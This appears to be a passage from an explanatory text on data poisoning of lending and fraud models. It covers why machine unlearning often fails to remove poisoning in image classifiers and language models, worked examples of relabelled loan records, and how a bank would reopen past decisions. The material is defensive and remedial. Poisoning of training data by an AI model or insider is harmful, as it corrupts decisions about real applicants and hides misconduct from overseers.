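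Methods that adjust a finished model without fully retraining it have done badly at removing the effects of poisoning. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed against several types of poisoning, even with a generous computing budget and the poisoned records already identified. Deletion did work on the backdoored tree model described earlier, but that was one experiment with one kind of attack.

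A bank will also rarely find all the poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found that most unlearning methods, even retraining from scratch without the records found, work only if the defender has identified most of the manipulated data.

When labels have been altered, deletion can fail even if the bank finds every false record. If the clerk had relabelled 20 of the group's 30 defaults instead of 11, the recorded default rate would be 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. Deleting all 20 false records would also remove 20 real defaulters from the data, leaving 10 in 180, or 5.6 per cent. That is still below the 10 per cent limit, so the bank would go on lending. Restoring the original labels brings the rate back to 15 per cent. To do this, the bank needs the old labels, from the ledger or from its payment records, as well as a list of the false ones.

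The poison may also have spread to records the insider never touched. Suppose a bribed investigator's 12 false verdicts make a fraud model stop flagging payments to new shops. Over the next two months, the model passes 200 more frauds, and customers dispute 150 of them. The other 50 enter the training data labeled as genuine. Correcting the 12 verdicts does not correct those 50 labels, so the bank has to recheck everything the poisoned model passed, along with any labels other models produced from its output.

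### Reopening past decisions

Repairing a poisoned model does not correct the decisions it has already made. The bank can use the repaired version to rescore every application since the poisoned model's release and list the cases where the result changes. It can do this only if it kept each applicant's details as they were at the time, including those of people it refused.

Loans the bank should not have made are the simpler problem. It can set aside more money for losses and look for accomplices among the borrowers, but it cannot fairly withdraw loans from those who told the truth. People it wrongly refused are easier to overlook, because they may never have learned why the bank turned them down. In the earlier example, relabelling four repaid loans as defaults was enough to shut out a whole group. The bank would have to write to those applicants and invite them to apply again.

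The lender would also have to correct the four borrowers' records. If it had reported their loans to a credit bureau as defaults, other lenders would have seen the false entries and might have refused the borrowers too, or trained their own models on those entries.

Two Sigma could calculate how much to repay its clients because it knew what each fund should have earned. A lender can identify the applicants it wrongly refused but can only estimate their losses.
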